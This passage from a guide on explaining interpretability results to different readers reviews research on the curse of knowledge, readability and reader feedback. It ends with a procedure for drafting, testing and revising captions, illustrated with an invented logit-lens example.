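The caption opens with a summary for readers to quote. Without one, they might write their own, such as "the AI first works out the country", which is shorter and more memorable than any summary the evidence supports. "Word" is accurate because every entry in the table is a whole word. If the table included fragments such as "vah", the caption would need "word or part of a word".

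If readers know the model only through a chatbot, the caption should add that the chatbot may also use instructions, search results and earlier messages, none of which appear in the table.

The team can quickly test the caption by giving it to some readers and a version without the opening summary to others, then taking both away and asking everyone to explain the table to a colleague. The team can then count how many people in each group claim that the model went from the country to the city. A reader could repeat the summary from memory without understanding it, so everyone should also answer a question about a new table, such as one in which "metal" ranks first halfway through a sentence about the chemical symbol for gold.

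## Writing for readers unlike oneself

Anyone who writes a caption has to guess which words readers know and what they will conclude from them. This is harder because authors usually know far more about the model than their readers do. Developers who were trained in machine learning and had written instructions to be clear still wrote explanations that few patients could have followed.

### 194 developers and an eye test

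Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied 194 graduate students taking a course in software engineering and machine learning. Of these students, 63 percent had some experience in data science and 51 percent in software engineering, from internships, research or jobs. They had also had four hours of teaching on explanation techniques, which briefly covered the needs of different audiences.

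The task took about eight hours and concerned an imaginary low-cost device that photographs the eye and grades diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The students received a trained model and wrote a general explanation of the device and an individual explanation of one patient's result.

In the first experiment, 124 students chose their own audience and received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The versions differed in length and in the purpose they gave, and the students judged for themselves whether they had complied. Which version they received made little difference. In the second experiment, a semester later, all 70 students received the detailed policy and lost marks if they ignored it. They were also told that the general explanation was for nurses and the individual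 one for patients.

Nahar and colleagues found four common failures.

| Failure | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable even for experts, or technically wrong | Importance values for the top row of pixels, printed as a list of numbers | 7% of individual and 12% of general explanations |
| Needs machine learning expertise | An eye image with highlighted areas and no account of what they mean | 88% of individual explanations without enforcement, 86% with it |
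| Needs medical expertise | "Neovascularization" in a patient's handout, with no definition | 22% of individual explanations |
| Ignores how people will use the device | Lower accuracy for some groups of patients, with no advice to nurses to take extra care with them | 66% of all explanations |

Enforcement raised compliance with most of the policy's requirements, but only 47 percent of students explained how to report harm, and only 20 percent said which personal data the device had used. Some students invited users to report problems but gave no contact details. The only failure that became significantly less common was ignoring how people would use the device, and this improved mostly in the general explanations. With enforcement, 24 percent of general explanations still had this fault, compared with 79 percent of individual explanations.

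The policy also required an eighth-grade reading level for untrained readers, roughly that of a 13-year-old. Only four explanations met it, and no student met it in both documents. This result makes the explanations seem harder to read than they were, because the researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which is based on words per sentence and syllables per word. The formula gives "You have diabetic retinopathy" a grade of 18, so naming the disease even a few times raises a handout's score.

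A few students did write for patients. One handout said that the scan showed a serious condition, explained that new blood vessels could lead to blindness, and told the patient to see a specialist urgently. The clinicians whom the researchers consulted wanted less information than even the good handouts contained. For example, some handouts taught patients how to read a highlighted image they could have left out.

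No nurse or patient read the explanations, so the percentages are the researchers' own judgements. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 40, but this shows only that they applied the same standard. The researchers had interviewed clinicians and patients, and they concede that they may be more critical than ordinary users. The students had no access to clinicians, though a team in industry might. The effect of enforcement is also uncertain, because the two experiments used different classes and only the second specified the readers.

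Still, the students' comments suggest what went wrong. They complained about having to write in simple language, but rarely mentioned how hard it is to know what a patient would want explained.

### Why authors overestimate their readers

Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate what others know the curse of knowledge. In *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, Newton (1990) had people tap the rhythms of familiar songs on a desk. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half of the songs, but listeners identified about 3 percent. Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri (2019), who report these figures in *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication*, point out that the tappers filled in the missing melody in their heads.

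Xiong and colleagues looked for the same effect with graphs in four small experiments, with 85 students in all. Each student read one of three stories about an election, which drew attention to different features of the same graph. The students then predicted what people who knew none of the stories would notice. Although they were told to ignore the story, they tended to predict the features it had emphasised. In the first experiment, the emphasised features averaged 2.63 on a scale of predicted prominence from 0 to 5, and the others averaged 0.87. When students read the story without seeing the features marked on the graph, the averages were closer, at 2.48 and 1.79.

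The researchers didn't show the graph to people who didn't know any of the stories, so we don't know how far off the students' predictions were. But students who knew different stories made different predictions about the same audience, and those predictions can't all be right.

Someone who has spent a week testing whether a model uses "Italy" will probably see that word first in a logit-lens plot, while a newcomer may see a dark patch in the corner. *Do You See What I See?* (2024) reports that what people noticed in a graph without prompting often didn't match its intended message, even when the design followed best practice. In *Jurassic Mark* (2021), people inspecting one set of marks missed a dinosaur shape formed by another set.

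The more people learn, the more they may overestimate what others know. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students answered 40 trivia questions three times and saw the right answer each time. After each question, they estimated how many others would know the answer without studying it. Their scores rose from 43 to 88 percent, but their average overestimate grew from 9 to 12 percentage points, and they became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. In a second experiment, the overestimates grew only for questions whose answers the students had learned.

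Tullis and Feder argue that a question people find hard is probably hard for others too, but that they lose this clue once they learn the answer. The question then feels easy, and they have nothing to replace the clue. This would explain why warnings and rewards did not remove the bias in earlier studies they cite. Trying harder to think of the reader gives an author no new information about that reader. If they are right, people who have just learned to read logit-lens plots should write down what confused them before they forget.

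Authors may also overrate how well they understand their own subject. *The Curse of Expertise* reports that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, but after writing full explanations they were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge.

### Text written by a language model

Many teams will be tempted to have a language model write the text beside a plot. The study by Truss and colleagues tested this with seven charts that explained a model's decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, received an image of each chart, together with details of the task, the data and the model's performance. The prompt asked for six parts:

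- what the AI does
- what kind of chart it is
- how to read it
- what it shows in this case
- an example or analogy
- what it means in practice

On average, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust by 0.26. Perceived understanding improved for every chart, with gains ranging from 0.19 points for a biography with highlighted words to 0.53 for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, produced similar gains of 0.43 in perceived understanding and 0.30 in trust.

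Even apart from the lack of a comprehension test, the gain in trust may not mean that the text made the chart clearer. The prompt told the model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so it wrote in the text for the circuit board that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93 percent of defects instead of 82. This good news could have raised trust by itself, and people who saw only the chart didn't get it.

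The same text also contained a useful warning that the heatmap shows where the model found an anomaly but not why it occurred. A team could ask for warnings like this and leave out the prompt's request for good news. But the experiment included no human-written text, so it doesn't show that a language model judges readers better than human authors do. It also doesn't show that a model can adapt to different readers, because each text addressed non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers at once.

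Language models can also check drafts. Nahar and colleagues compared a model's coding of the students' work with their own and corrected 92 of 868 labels as a result of the disagreements. They found language models unreliable for another part of the coding, apparently the four failures. A model may therefore be better at noticing that a handout has no contact details than at judging whether a patient could follow it.

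### One document in layers

Separate captions for three audiences can drift apart as people edit them. A layered document avoids this by starting with a plain summary and adding detail further down, so that readers can stop when they have enough. For the invented Colosseum results, it could have three layers:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Model X predicted "Rome". Researchers could read "Italy" partway through the calculation, but changing the country there rarely changed the answer. |
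| Explanation | The four-row table, what its percentages mean, and the results of the swap on 124 prompts |
| Full detail | The lens and its normalisation, the rank of "Rome" at each layer, the control prompt, the failures and a script |

The most important limit must be in the summary, because some readers will stop there. Lower layers of the explanation can make a statement more precise but shouldn't have to correct it. If the summary included the claim that the model works out the country first, a correction in the third layer would come too late for most non-engineers.

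*Understanding Plain English summaries* (Kirkpatrick, Gaisford and colleagues, 2017), a study of medical research reports, gives some evidence about the top layer. Using better guidance, the original authors rewrote 40 summaries meant for the public, and a professional medical writer separately edited the same 40. Sixty members of the public then read six summaries each and rated how much they had understood.

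| Version | Ratings of "understood all" |
|---|---|
| Original | 56% |
| Rewritten by the authors | 61% |
| Edited by the medical writer | 72% |

None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, although the difference between the original and the edited version came close (p = 0.06). Both new versions scored significantly better on a readability formula. So guidance helped authors use shorter words and sentences, but it isn't clear that this helped readers. The study didn't test comprehension or compare a layered document with separate ones, so it is better evidence for careful work on the summary than for layering.

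*Explaining with Examples* (2021), a study of introductions to unfamiliar charts, advises presenters to get feedback from people with different levels of expertise. Their feedback is especially important for a layered document, because engineers and non-engineers start with the same summary.

### Revising after trials with real readers

Xiong and colleagues recall a bus timetable that researchers designed in the style of a Mondrian painting and hung in a school cafeteria. The researchers learned only from feedback that many people had taken it for art. They could not have discovered this by rereading the timetable themselves, because they already knew what it was.

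The form of the feedback seems to matter. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) had 142 students listen to ambiguous voicemails, such as one praising a dance class. The students knew whether the speaker had enjoyed the class, but the friend who received the message didn't. The students rated how sarcastic the message would sound to the friend, from 1 to 7, then rated it again. Before the second rating, some read how the friend had taken the message, for example that she couldn't wait to join the class. Others learned only how accurate their first rating was, and a control group got no feedback.

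| Follow-up | Second rating when the student knew the speaker was sarcastic | Second rating when the student knew the speaker was sincere |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 3.75 | 3.11 |
| Accuracy of the rating | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| The friend's reaction | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Both kinds of feedback made the ratings more accurate, but only the friend's reaction stopped the students' private knowledge from affecting them. This may be partly because the friend always took the message as sincere, so students could learn to answer "sincere" every time. However, students who were told only how accurate they were could have learned the same rule, and their private knowledge still affected their ratings.

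The claim that authors would revise better after this kind of feedback is an inference, because the students judged messages and did not write any. It suggests that authors should read people's written retellings of the plot. Knowing that 60 percent of readers misunderstood the plot is enough to see that something is wrong, but a retelling such as "the AI looked up the country, then the city" shows what to fix.

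A readability score can distract writers. *Helping patient educators meet health literacy needs* describes trials of an editing tool for health information. Many writers kept checking whether shorter words and sentences had improved the reading grade, so the developers showed the grade to one decimal place, although they considered differences of less than one grade meaningless. This kept writers motivated but also encouraged them to write for the formula.

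In a review of research on graphs, Zacks and Franconeri (2020) call repeated revision and experiments with users critical tools for effective design. This is only a recommendation, but it addresses the cause that Tullis and Feder identified, because a trial with users supplies the missing information about readers. A language model or a layered format doesn't supply that information by itself.

### When a simplification is acceptable

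Plain language does conflict with technical complexity, but less than it seems to. One student in the eye-screening study objected that it can be "at odds with the complexity inherent in automated systems", but a patient doesn't need to know what a confusion matrix is, and leaving it out doesn't make the handout less true. Plain writing can also help people understand. In *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding*, readers scored 58 percent for understanding on abstracts in an accessible style, compared with 48 percent for a traditional style. Their confidence was also higher, at 58 percent compared with 44 percent, so readers who misunderstand a plain text may be more confident in their mistake.

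The conflict arises when the missing detail would have changed what readers expect. A simplification is therefore acceptable if readers who take it at face value could not reasonably make a false prediction from it. Three plain sentences about the Colosseum readout illustrate this, again with invented results.

| Sentence | Prediction it licenses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The model gives 'Rome' a 93 percent chance of coming next." | If the software draws the next word at random from the model's probabilities, it will be "Rome" about 93 times in 100 | Acceptable, because the prediction is true |
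| "The model works out the country first and then the city." | Changing the country partway through will usually change the answer | Unacceptable, because this happened for only 18 of 124 prompts |
| "Halfway through, researchers could read 'Italy' in the calculation." | Running the lens again will show "Italy" | Acceptable if read literally, but needs a trial |

The sentence about reading "Italy" is the difficult case because it doesn't say whether the model uses the country. People in Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi's study readily made up rules for reading charts, so many readers may assume that the model does. Adding "but changing the country there rarely changed the answer" should prevent that assumption.

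A readability formula can help authors find long sentences, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and here it would give the false sentence a higher score. On the Flesch reading ease scale (higher is easier), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, the false sentence, "The model works out the country first and then the city", scores 88. The sentence about "Italy" with its addition scores 48, just below the 50 often recommended for non-specialists. Splitting it in two and dropping "but" raises the score to 54 without making either part less accurate.

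A good simplification must avoid false predictions and also allow the true ones that readers need for their decision. "The model is complicated" leads readers to no false predictions, but it is useless. Authors can't always tell whether a prediction is false. Without the swap test, nobody would know whether "the country first and then the city" was right, so the caption would have to say that researchers hadn't tested it.

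### One explanation, three audiences

The following procedure combines these remedies. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **State the claim and its scope.** Before drafting, write down what the evidence supports. For the Colosseum, the claim is that Model X's layer-20 state often contains a readable country on landmark prompts, but changing it there rarely changes the answer. The scope is one model, one layer, the last position and 200 prompts, and the test doesn't settle whether the country matters elsewhere in the model. Every version has to agree with this sheet.
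2. **Draft.** Write the summary first, then the detail that each audience needs for its decision. List the predictions that each sentence licenses, and remove or correct any sentence that licenses a false one. A language model can help with the wording and the list, but someone should check both against the sheet.
3. **Test.** Give the draft to five people from each audience. Ask them to retell it without looking, then to answer questions with right answers, including one about a case the draft doesn't mention.
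4. **Revise.** The author should read the retellings in full and start with the mistake that would do most harm. Suppose three of the five non-engineers write that the AI finds the country first. The author could put the result of the swap before the word "Italy", then check that the engineers' version still agrees with the sheet.
5. **Retest with new people.** The first readers have already learned from the questions. If 30 percent of readers would still make the mistake, there is only a 3 percent chance that ten new readers would all avoid it. If 10 percent would make it, the chance is 35 percent, so an auditor's report may need a larger trial than a blog post.

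If the mistake remains after two revisions, the author can leave "Italy" out of the version for non-engineers. A reader who only wants to know what the model predicted loses little, but an auditor who has to judge a claim about "Italy" still needs the word and may need someone to explain the swap test in person.
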